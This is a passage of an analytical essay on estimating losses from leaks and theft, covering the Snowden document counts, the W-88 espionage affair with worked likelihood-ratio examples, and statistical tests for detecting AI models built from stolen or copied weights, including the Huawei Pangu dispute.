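In May 2016 the center was still assessing Tier One and had no plans to assess the other two. The House Intelligence Committee objected that the center's work could not be "a complete accounting" of the damage, and that it did not cover Snowden's motives, whether he was a foreign agent, or how to improve security. Most of this complaint seems fair, because Directive 732 requires an assessment to cover any foreign involvement and, where appropriate, to recommend ways of preventing a repeat. An assessment that covers only published documents will also understate the loss if an adversary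 holds others.

The committee's own review was also limited, because its staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible trial witness, for fear of disrupting a prosecution. The committee concluded that he had caused "tremendous damage" and that the full scope of the damage remained unknown. These findings are compatible, because the known losses can be severe even if there may be others.

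emptywheel drew a different conclusion from the center's decision to stop at Tier One. It argued that officials must have watched for signs that the other documents had spread, found none, and decided that Russia and other adversaries probably did not have them. That is possible. But officials may also have lacked the staff, or seen little point in repeating the Pentagon's work, so the decision is weak evidence about who has the documents.

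### What the response cost

Officials also conveyed the size of the loss by estimating its cost. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March 2014 that limiting the damage would take about two years and might cost billions of dollars, according to Nextgov's *Snowden's Security Breach Could Cost the U.S. Billions, Top General Says* (2014). The House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2016 that the government had already spent hundreds of millions and would eventually spend billions. The intelligence agencies had no overall estimate.

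Critics noticed that the Pentagon initially asked for no extra money, telling congressional staff in February 2014 that it needed nothing beyond what Congress had already appropriated. emptywheel's *Congressional Priorities for Defense Intelligence Agency* (2015) suggested that the DIA might have overestimated what Snowden took and so had less to repair. But the review was only seven months old in February 2014, and the Pentagon may not yet have known what it would have to replace.

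Spending after a compromise is a poor measure of what an insider took. The NSA spent tens of millions of dollars replacing every computer Snowden had been able to use, and the cables, because he might have left a bug or virus in them. The replacement would have cost the same however many documents he had copied.

### Snowden's account

In October 2013 Snowden told *The New York Times* that he had given journalists all the documents he downloaded and kept no copies. He also denied seeking military information. VICE News found no articles from the first two years of coverage that drew on the Defense Department files. This fits his denial, but it would also be true if he took the files and the journalists declined to publish them.

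Earlier statements are hard to reconcile with Snowden's claim to have kept nothing. In June 2013 Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the documents, said he believed Snowden had others, which Snowden did not think anyone should publish. In July Snowden wrote to a former senator about "the secrets I continue to protect". He may have destroyed the rest before October, as his supporters believe, but there is no public proof that he did.

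Greenwald later said that the journalists had received 9,000 to 10,000 documents. If that count is complete and Snowden handed over everything he took, he took less than one per cent of the official total, and Tier Two, at 200,000 documents, was about 20 times too large. Both sides could be partly right if Snowden copied far more within the network than he carried out. He faced criminal charges and had reason to play down what he took, and the agencies had reason to stress the harm.

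There is also no clear public evidence about which unpublished documents a foreign government has. The House Intelligence Committee quoted a senior Russian parliamentarian as saying that Snowden "did share intelligence" with Russia, but the quotation doesn't identify any documents or explain how the speaker knew. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Daily Beast that Snowden had probably encrypted the files, so even a government that obtained them might not be able to read them.

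### Who wanted a large number

In his interview, Alexander described a count of more than a million documents that Snowden had touched or might have downloaded. Greenwald called the figure of 1.7 million "a pure fabrication" in The Intercept. He was right that officials had no count of stolen documents, but the interview doesn't show that anyone invented the number.

There is better evidence that politicians used the 1.7 million figure. After classified briefings, members of both parties pressed the DIA for material they could release, and some wanted to damage Snowden's credibility. VICE News also reported that the White House had secretly authorised declassifying parts of the DIA's assessment so that two Republican lawmakers could challenge Snowden's image as a heroic whistleblower. VICE News concluded that the figure came from the Pentagon's talking points, but CBS had broadcast it more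 than three weeks before the Pentagon sent them.

emptywheel went further and argued that the DIA had left out the blank documents to get the most inflammatory number. This is not convincing, since including them would have produced a larger one. Political pressure is a good reason to ask for the method behind a figure, but it doesn't prove that the figure is wrong.

### How much has surfaced

Official statements about how much has become public also conflict. Riechmann's *Costs of Snowden leak still mounting 5 years later* reported in June 2018 that Bill Evanina, head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, put the share that journalists had released at about 1 per cent. One per cent of 1.5 million is 15,000 documents, which is at least ten times the number published by August 2016 and more than Greenwald said the journalists had ever received. Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner,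 thought the number of published NSA documents was in the hundreds.

Evanina may have been rounding up, or counting something other than documents. The House Intelligence Committee's figure is better because it has a date and comes from an NSA count.

The agencies kept assessing the damage after publication. In May 2016 Clapper still could not be certain how much harm Snowden had done, according to emptywheel's *James Clapper's Latest Effort to Fearmonger About Snowden's Damage* (2016). In 2018 the agencies were finishing their seventh classified assessment. Steven Aftergood, an expert on declassification, told Riechmann that foreign targets might take years to recognise what a disclosure meant for them and adapt.

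### A scale for other cases

Tier Three grouped together documents backed by quite different evidence, from a successful download to an entry in a search index. The scale below separates them. An assessor should first remove blanks and duplicates, then put each document in the highest tier that the evidence supports. Each tier needs its own dated count, because people tend to quote a combined total later as the number stolen.

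| Tier | Evidence required | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | The document is public, in whole or in part, and the owner has matched it to the original | "It got out, and any adversary can now have the published part." |
| 2. Held by a known recipient | The owner has seen the recipient's copy, or the recipient has described contents that only a copy would reveal | "This recipient has it." An adversary's possession needs separate proof. |
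| 3. Collected with a leaked document | Forensic evidence that the same act of copying covered this document and one in tier 1 or 2 | "It probably got out", with an estimate of how probable and a note on whether the insider selected |
| 4. Copied inside the network | A record of a completed download, but none of the copy leaving | "The insider copied it and may have taken it." |
| 5. Touched | A log or search index shows that the insider's account or software reached it | "The insider could have copied it." |
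| 6. Within reach, no trace | The insider had access, but the records are missing or incomplete | "We cannot rule out a loss." It counts only towards the upper bound. |

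## Inferring theft from a rival's later weapons

A country with no record of a theft may first suspect one when a rival builds a weapon that resembles its own secret design. In the 1990s, for example, China tested a series of small nuclear warheads, and some analysts at the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, doubted that Chinese scientists had designed them unaided. The dispute lasted for years, partly because officials treated the resemblance as proof of theft without asking how likely the resemblance was if nobody had stolen anything.

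### How much a resemblance is worth

An assessor can weigh a resemblance the same way as a search that finds nothing, by using a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if a theft had occurred and if it had not.

Suppose the probability of theft, based on other evidence, is 20 per cent. The rival then unveils a warhead that, like the owner's, is smaller than the rival's old ones. Perhaps 90 per cent of thieves would do this, but so would 60 per cent of rivals who had stolen nothing, because all rivals want lighter warheads and face the same physics. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/60, or 1.5. In 100 similar cases, we would expect 20 thefts. We would see the resemblance in 18 of those and in 48 of the other 80 cases, so the probability of theft rises to 18 in 66, or about 27 per cent.

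Suppose instead that the rival's warhead exactly matches the owner's on a secret measurement. Perhaps only half of thieves would reproduce that measurement, since the rest would adapt the design to their own materials, but a match might occur in just 1 per cent of cases without theft. A match would then be 50 times as likely with theft as without it. We would expect to see one in 10 of the 20 thefts and in 0.8 of the 80 other cases, which makes the probability of theft about 93 per cent.

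The exact match is much better evidence, even though fewer thieves would produce it. Investigators can easily miss this if they ask only whether theft would explain what they see. The probability of theft also depends on the prior probability. If the prior were 2 per cent, the same exact match would raise the probability only to about 50 per cent.

An assessor can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. A smaller warhead and a slimmer nose cone are not independent, because the smaller warhead makes the slimmer nose cone possible. Tests for copied AI models use the same arithmetic.

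It also matters where the match turns up. A secret measurement in the rival's weapon, like the shipyard's drafting mistake in the foreign propeller, is evidence that the rival used the information, while a measurement in the rival's files is evidence only that the rival had it. In the Chinese case, the exact matches were in a document, and the weapons showed only a general resemblance to American ones.

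### The tests that raised suspicion

Between 1992 and 1996 China conducted a series of nuclear tests, apparently to develop smaller, lighter warheads. It had conducted 45 tests since 1964, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox later argued that 45 tests were too few for China to have developed advanced warheads on its own.

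Quick success with few tests is more likely if a country has stolen information, so it is some evidence of theft. But a country that starts late already knows that a small warhead is possible, and it can use published research and better computers. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, argued that they had made important advances without espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, an overview for Congress last updated in 2006, they told him that they had begun work on miniaturised warheads in the 1970s, but that a lack of supercomputers had kept them from succeeding until a test on 25 September 1992. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but an early start would make their progress in the 1990s less surprising.

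In spring 1995, Energy Department analysts told their intelligence director, Notra Trulock, that they believed espionage had occurred. Trulock asked a group of about 15 analysts and weapons designers to check. The fullest public account of their work is *The Predicate*, a heavily redacted chapter of the Attorney General's review of the espionage investigation that followed. The designers, who had designed and tested dozens of warheads, could not rule out that China had made the advances on its own. One member thought the group would not have reached a consensus without a Chinese document it received that August.

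### The document from the walk-in

A "walk-in" is someone who offers to spy without being approached first. In 1995 a Chinese official handed American diplomats a stack of papers, apparently in Taiwan, and offered to work for the United States. Most had no intelligence value, but one was a secret Chinese military document from 1988.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*, that document had a chart with the weight, dimensions and explosive yield of six American warheads. It also gave the accuracy of the missiles that carried them and had freehand sketches of their reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down. The most important entry was for the W-88, the newest and most compact American warhead, which the Navy's Trident submarines carry. That entry included a top-secret detail about the shape of the W-88's first explosive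 stage, which helped make the warhead small.

Some of the entries were better evidence of espionage than others. Books and magazines had published some of the details, and several of the nose cones had been on display at military trade shows. A match on a published figure has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because China could have copied the figure from a magazine. The shape of the W-88's first stage was much stronger evidence.

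Even so, officials who had seen the document said it did not contain enough information to build an American-style warhead. A match can be strong evidence of a leak without showing who was responsible, as was the case here. The W-88 details were printed in a classified booklet kept on Navy ships, at Air Force bases and elsewhere, and one official said they could have come from "thousands of places in the U.S. government".

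The document's origin was also in doubt. In 1996 the CIA concluded that the walk-in was working for Chinese intelligence, which raised the question of why China would reveal its own spying. The Congressional Research Service listed several possible explanations. China might have wanted to build up the walk-in's credibility, make its nuclear deterrent look stronger, set off a disruptive spy hunt, or cast suspicion on Chinese students in America so that they would come home. It might also have blundered. Alternatively, the walk-in might have sold the papers for his own benefit, or a rival of China might have planted them. According to the encyclopaedia article *Cox Report*, the academic Hui Zhang wrote in 2025 that the walk-in's intentions remained unexplained.

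A planted document can still prove that a country had the secrets in it. If Chinese intelligence supplied accurate, secret figures, then it had those figures, whatever its motive for sending them. If a rival of China wrote the document, the figures show only that the rival had them. Whoever sent the document chose what to put in it, so the assessor can't use it as an upper bound on what China held, which may have been much more.

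### How the experts' conclusion changed on its way to the FBI

The expert group finished on 8 September 1995 with nine carefully worded statements. The members agreed that the compromise had helped China by showing what was achievable and which unproductive approaches to avoid, but they thought China might have made the observed advances on its own.

The FBI never received the nine statements. Energy Department intelligence staff briefed the bureau orally on 31 October, with no weapons designer present, and presented a dissenting member's view as the group's unanimous conclusion. One attendee recalled that the briefers emphasised how few tests China had needed and implied that espionage had clearly occurred. The review team also criticised how the analysts had read the walk-in document. According to *The Predicate*, the analysts saw in it what they already expected to see.

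On 10 October an FBI agent had reported, secondhand, that China could possibly have come up with the information without help, though this was not probable, and that no one could trace a leak to a particular laboratory. The FBI nonetheless concentrated on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. The review team concluded that the FBI spent 1996 to early 1999 investigating "the wrong crime".

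Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and he was in jail from December 1999 until September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him. By then investigators had moved on to the Pentagon and its contractors.

### The Cox Report and the April 1999 assessment

The Cox Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. The committee completed a classified version in January 1999 and released a public one on 25 May. It originally investigated satellite launches in China, and its staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998. John Spratt, a Democratic member, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee heard testimony on the warhead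 losses at just two hearings, so its record on them was "much thinner" than the one on satellites.

The intelligence agencies had meanwhile made their own damage assessment at the committee's urging. George Tenet, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, released the main findings on 21 April. The most complete public text is the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. A widely used online copy of the CIA's release lacks four of the findings, including the admission that the assessors could not determine the full extent of the loss.

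| Question | Cox Committee | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles | At least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the W-88's, and on various design concepts |
| Did it obtain blueprints? | It may have | Unknown |
| How did the information help? | It saved years of work and helped China to test a new generation of warheads | It "probably accelerated" work on future weapons by steering China away from less promising designs |
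| Would China copy American warheads? | Exact copies would be difficult, but new Chinese warheads would use elements of American designs | It was more likely to use the information in its own designs than to copy |
| How good was China's position now? | Its design information was "on a par with our own" | Its programme still had significant deficiencies |

The two groups disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Neither knew whether China had blueprints, and neither expected an exact copy of the W-88. The committee acknowledged that, with so much unknown, it was hard to say how far the losses had accelerated China's work. But it put this caveat in the body of a long chapter and stated in the summary, without qualification, that the thefts had saved China years.

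The agencies' wording fit the evidence better. They called the effect probable and gave no number of years, because nobody had a sound way to calculate one. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, under former senator Warren Rudman, reviewed the affair that June and judged the April assessment the most accurate. The board rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W-88.

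### Five kinds of statement

According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer who led the assessment, told his team to distinguish between what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence, and what they speculated from experience.

The published findings don't have these labels, but most can be sorted by their wording:

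- **Known:** China obtained classified American nuclear weapons information by espionage.
- **Not known:** whether China had acquired design documents or blueprints, and whether it had passed American secrets to other countries.
- **Not knowable:** how much each source of information had contributed to China's advances.
- **Judged:** espionage probably accelerated the Chinese programme.
- **Speculated:** now that it had more modern American technology, China might be readier to share its older technology with others.

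Unknown facts and unknowable ones call for different responses. An intelligence service can look for a defector who might reveal whether China has blueprints, but no defector could say exactly how China's programme would have gone without espionage. What counts as unknowable may change, so an assessor who calls something unknowable should give the reason.

Readers should also check whether a summary has presented a judgement as a fact. "Probably accelerated" is a judgement about China's use of the stolen information. It follows from the known theft only with further evidence about how Chinese designers worked, most of which remains secret.

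The team included weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as well as intelligence analysts and the FBI. This was sensible, given what had happened in 1995, but it meant the laboratories under suspicion helped judge the damage. Tenet therefore also appointed an outside panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser.

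The panel read the assessment, questioned the team, and agreed. It checked the team's reasoning rather than investigating again, since the review was done within about five weeks and relied on the team's evidence. The panel then helped the team write the public findings, so those findings are not independent of the panel.

The panel added its own observations in the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*. It recommended watching how China tried to fill the remaining gaps in its programme, because this would show where the programme was heading. It warned that the agencies had too few analysts with technical and language skills and had to pull them off other work to assess the compromise. The panel also thought such losses mattered more than before, because the United States was doing less research to stay ahead of countries that used its secrets.

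### Why nobody could divide the credit

The assessors listed six sources of China's progress: espionage, contact with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the media, declassified American information, and China's own work. They concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". A senior official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* that the experts could determine neither how much China got from espionage nor its relative importance.

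Better records might not have shown how much the spying helped. Suppose a Chinese designer learns from a spy that a certain shape works, and a colleague hears the same thing at a conference. With neither source, the programme would have taken three years longer. Removing only one of them would not have delayed it, because the other would have supplied the same fact. Each source therefore seems to have contributed nothing, although together they saved three years.

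Sources can also complement each other. A magazine article might identify a promising shape, and a stolen document might supply its dimensions. If the two together saved the rival three years but neither is useful alone, the work would have taken three years longer if either one had been missing. Crediting each source with that delay gives a total of six years, though only three were saved. There is no single correct way to divide the credit.

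An assessor can still ask the narrower question of how much longer the work would have taken if the rival had lacked the stolen information but kept everything else. That extra time is the loss that better security could have prevented. The estimate will usually be a range, and it depends on when the rival would have learned the same thing by other means. The physicist Gordon Prather thought that the Energy Department had declassified so much in the 1990s that China had no need to spy. He would presumably have put the extra time close to zero, at least for anything China needed after the declassification.

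Assessors can be confident that espionage helped a weapons programme without being able to say how much. The April assessors wrote that the information had probably accelerated the programme, but not by how much. The Cox Committee went further and described the gain in "years", which requires an estimate of how fast China would have progressed alone.

### The Stanford critique

In December 1999 scholars at Stanford University published *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a detailed attack on the Cox Report's treatment of Chinese politics, missiles, scientific exchanges and nuclear weapons. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the nuclear chapter, thought the committee had failed to answer three questions: what China had obtained beyond what was already public; whether China could use this to field new warheads without nuclear tests, which it had agreed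 to stop in 1996; and how such warheads would affect American security.

Panofsky found no public evidence tracing any Chinese weapon to a stolen design. China had tested a device that might use principles similar to the W-88's, but it was believed to be larger and "not even remotely a copy". He had similarly written earlier, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the committee had not shown that the loss had any direct influence on Chinese weapons. This is his best argument, because it distinguishes having a stolen design from using it. It does not rule out use, since a designer can learn from a stolen drawing without copying it.

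Panofsky's argument about testing was weaker. He thought it extremely unlikely that China could field a new generation of warheads without further tests. But China had just completed a series of tests and could deploy the designs it had proved by 1996. Stolen information could already have helped with those designs.

Panofsky also argued that even the worst case would not matter much militarily. China had about 450 nuclear weapons and the United States about 10,000. Smaller warheads would mainly let China put its missiles on mobile launchers, where they could survive an attack. This might make a crisis safer, because a country that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to fire them first. Because the argument concerns the harm from a theft, it would apply even if everything the committee wrote about espionage were true. But it depends on China's force remaining small.

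The critique has its own mistakes. It dates the April 1999 assessment to 1998. It describes the W-88 as a design about 30 years old, while an Energy Department letter quoted in *The Predicate* puts its development in 1984. And it accuses the committee of discussing only theft, although the committee also described China's use of open publications and contacts with American scientists.

Nicholas Rostow, the Cox Committee's former deputy staff director, replied that its report was factually accurate and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. He described the critique as an attempt to restate its authors' views on relations with China. His point about classified evidence is fair, since a lack of public evidence doesn't show that the committee had none. But secret evidence can't fully explain why the committee was so much more confident than Walpole's team, which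 had access to the most sensitive intelligence. Jeremiah's panel, which reviewed the team's work, agreed with its more cautious conclusions, as did Rudman's.

The Chinese government denied the charges in July 1999. It said China had learned through its own efforts to build neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, and to miniaturise warheads. The government would have said this whether or not it was true, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

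### Checking the forecasts

Both sides made predictions in 1999 that we can now compare with the missiles China has deployed. The important predictions involve two mobile intercontinental missiles, the DF-31 and DF-41, and the DF-5, a large, much older missile based in a silo. They also involve multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver warheads to several targets.

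| Forecast in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China could deploy the DF-31 as soon as 2002 (Cox Committee) | It entered service around 2006 |
| China would have at least 22 DF-41s by 2005–2010 (a table reproduced by Johnston and colleagues) | It had none by then, and first paraded the missile in 2019 |
| China's roughly 20 missiles able to reach the United States were unlikely to more than double in a decade (Panofsky) | Correct for the decade: the Pentagon's 2010 figures imply about 30 to 35. By 2024 it put China's intercontinental missiles at about 400 |
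| American information could help China to develop MIRVs for a future mobile missile (intelligence agencies) | The Pentagon reported MIRVs on the silo-based DF-5 in 2015. The mobile DF-41, which came later, can probably carry several warheads |

Panofsky was right about the next ten years, but his assessment is wrong if read as describing a lasting limit. China built hundreds of new missile silos after 2020, and the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024. His claim that the worst case would be of little military concern is therefore harder to defend today, although this growth has more to do with Chinese policy and industrial capacity than with the shape of one warhead.

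China's deployment of new mobile missiles, which the Cox Committee correctly predicted, does little to support the committee's claims about theft. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) also expected more accurate, solid-fuelled missiles, possibly with multiple warheads, and noted that other nuclear powers had done the same. China wanted missiles that could survive a first strike, which gave it a reason to develop mobile missiles and the light warheads they need. If the chance that China would deploy such missiles by 2020 was 90 per cent with stolen designs and 80 per cent without them, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. Their deployment would then raise a 20 per cent probability of theft to about 22 per cent.

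The first Chinese MIRVs are even weaker evidence of theft. The agencies wrote in 1999 that China had been technically able to put MIRVs on the DF-5 for many years and had chosen not to. The missile can lift several fairly heavy warheads, so China did not need a warhead as compact as the W-88.

Timing might be better evidence than deployment alone, though it is not conclusive, because stolen information should speed up a weapon's development. The DF-31 entered service about four years after the committee's earliest date. This doesn't show that espionage saved no time, because a new missile needs engines, guidance and a launcher as well as a warhead. China had stopped testing warheads a decade before the DF-31 entered service. If the warhead was finished before the rest of the missile, a theft could have saved years of warhead work without making deployment any earlier.

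A rival's failure to deploy a weapon does not prove that the stolen information went unused. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988, after the reported theft of American neutron-bomb data, and apparently never deployed one. Its designers might still have learned something from the data that they used elsewhere.

Outsiders can measure a missile on parade but cannot see the shape of the explosive inside its warhead. To show that China used the W-88 information, an investigator would need evidence from inside the programme, such as design records that cite the American figures or a designer's account of what changed after China received them. Such records eventually became available for Soviet atomic espionage, but China has not released any.

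## Testing whether a rival's AI model came from stolen weights

Outsiders can sometimes inspect a rival's AI model, which they cannot do with a rival's warhead. Some developers publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights private and only let customers send the model questions and read its answers. A company that suspects a rival of using its stolen weights can test the rival's model in either case, but tests on published weights are much stronger.

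The formal tests start from the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. They produce a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if that hypothesis is true. A p-value of one in a million does not mean that the rival has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. To estimate that chance, the assessor also needs a prior probability of theft and, for the other side of the likelihood ratio, an idea of how closely a stolen copy would match.

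### Comparing published weights

Many of a language model's layers contain thousands of small calculating units, each with its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because a developer could swap units 5 and 900, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Developers also set the weights at random before training. If two companies train their models separately, unit 5 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than to resemble any other unit there. If one company started from the other's weights, unit 5 in its model should still resemble unit 5 in the original, because further training adjusts the units without reordering them.

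Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, as they are when training began from separate random starting points. The owner does the following:

1. For one layer, measure how similar each unit in the first model is to each unit in the second.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
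3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
4. Convert *r* to a p-value, then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer has five units, and the best pairing keeps the first three in place but swaps the last two. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give an *r* at least that high, so the p-value is about 0.04. In a real layer with thousands of units, a random pairing would almost never come close to the original order.

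Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69 with extremely small p-values, many too small for the computer to store (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). Further training made little difference. The test still clearly matched Llama 2 with Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it that had trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2.

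The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data from different random starting points. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce. Real copies usually produce far smaller p-values, so an owner should not accuse a rival over a p-value of 0.03.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. In many current models, each of these units multiplies two numbers that come from separate sets of weights. A thief who reorders one set apparently has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The owner pairs the units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

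This version also works on models of different sizes and designs. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. On all the related pairs, the results were practically zero. The researchers imitated a thief trying to hide a copy by retraining each of a model's 32 unit layers from scratch, one at a time, and the test still detected every match. Nobody can list every possible disguise, so a thief might find one the researchers did not try.

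A match between two models does not show which came first, or whether both descend from a third. This is a serious limitation with open models, because many companies use them as a starting point. It matters less to a company that trained its model from scratch and never released the weights, because any related model must descend from that company's files. For that company, a match would establish copying, possession and use, but not who took the weights or how.

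### The Pangu dispute

A cruder comparison started a public dispute in the summer of 2025. On 30 June Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture of experts" model, in which only part of the network works on each token. Days later a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues thought Huawei had used "upcycling", copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture of experts and then training it further.

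Alibaba had already published Qwen2.5-14B, so Huawei would not have needed to steal it. The dispute was over whether Huawei had trained Pangu from scratch, as it said. The case is still a useful test of this kind of evidence because anyone could examine both models.

Yoon and colleagues compared attention matrices, the tables of weights that a model uses to relate tokens to one another. Each layer has four. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of their spread. This gave four curves per model, each with one point per layer. They rescaled every curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated how strongly the two models' curves correlated.

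The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that several known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba made by upcycling, had kept their parents' curves, so the measure can evidently detect a copy.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because Yoon and colleagues gave no false-positive rate. Models within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9 with one another, although Alibaba presumably trained many of them separately. A similar training recipe might therefore produce a high score without copying. The curves are also short and fairly smooth, so two can correlate strongly just because both rise towards the last layer.

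A later comparison of weight fingerprints, *Who Built This Model?* (2026), adds to this doubt. Two of the methods it covers gave scores near zero for unrelated models, but a third, labelled PDF, gave high scores. PDF is probably the parameter-distribution fingerprint that HonestAGI used. If so, the Pangu result is much weaker evidence than 0.927 suggests.

Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's, so it splits text into tokens differently. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had kept Qwen's weights and given the mismatched tokens random starting values. Huawei could have done this, but the accusation also depends on assuming that it did.

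Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed the model independently and trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The accusers also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Pangu's code, according to Zhang (2025). Huawei replied that it had followed the usual standards in using other developers' open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*) and had properly licensed and marked all such components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). This reasonably explains the notice, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights. A former employee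 also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a press report listed in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news.

This evidence justified suspicion but did not prove copying. Two better tests would be comparing the models unit by unit, as Zhu and colleagues do, and examining copies of Pangu that Huawei saved early in training. If Huawei started from random weights, the earliest copies should not resemble Qwen.

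### When only the answers are visible

If the rival keeps its weights private, the owner has to work from the outputs of the rival's model. Checking whether two models give similar answers is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared a suspect model's similarity to the source model with a baseline from unrelated models. They tested more than 600 models. Of the models they flagged as derived, 90 to 95 per cent were, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models. Those figures may not apply to a suspected theft, because the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters (weights), and a larger share of the flags will be false if few of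 the suspects are copies.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives exact p-values. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier. The owner samples passages from its own training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and correlates these probabilities with the passages' order in that data. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same passages, but not in the same random order, so there should be no correlation.

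The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages to detect it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that others had made by further training the open Pythia and OLMo models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 100,000 tokens of queries, or about 1,600 short passages, for each Pythia descendant and 5 million tokens for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. In three of those six, further training had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who hid a copy this way would have damaged it.

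The same test exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used research model. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to have been trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its results matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Extensive further training increases the number of queries the test needs. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴. A rival would probably notice that many queries. The test still works when the suspect model returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from its answers. But the owner must have kept a record of the order of its training data, so developers have a good reason to save one.

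Sometimes the owner has only text that a suspect model wrote, such as posts on social media. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for phrases in the text that matched the training data, and checked whether more of the matches came from data used late in training. Even for an unaltered Pythia model, 640,000 tokens of text were too few, with a typical p-value of 0.3. The typical p-value fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens.

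Researchers needed far less text from the suspect model when they could repeat the last part of the original model's training with the data in a different order, then check whether the original model predicted the text better than the retrained ones. In trials with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But a quarter of the trials gave a p-value above 0.06, and in small experimental models the method lost its statistical power after modest further training.

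These methods work best against a rival who isn't trying to evade them. *Stemma* (2026), another test that uses only a suspect model's text answers, explicitly assumes that nobody has changed the model or its interface to detect the test questions or alter the replies, but someone who has stolen a model may well do both.

### Planting a fingerprint in advance

An owner can make a later test easier by hiding a secret in its model before any theft. Zhu and colleagues describe one method, in which the owner trains the model to memorise a random string. The owner can later give a suspect model the beginning of the string and check whether it produces the rest. An unrelated model would have one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing a random 20-digit number, so one successful query could be enough.

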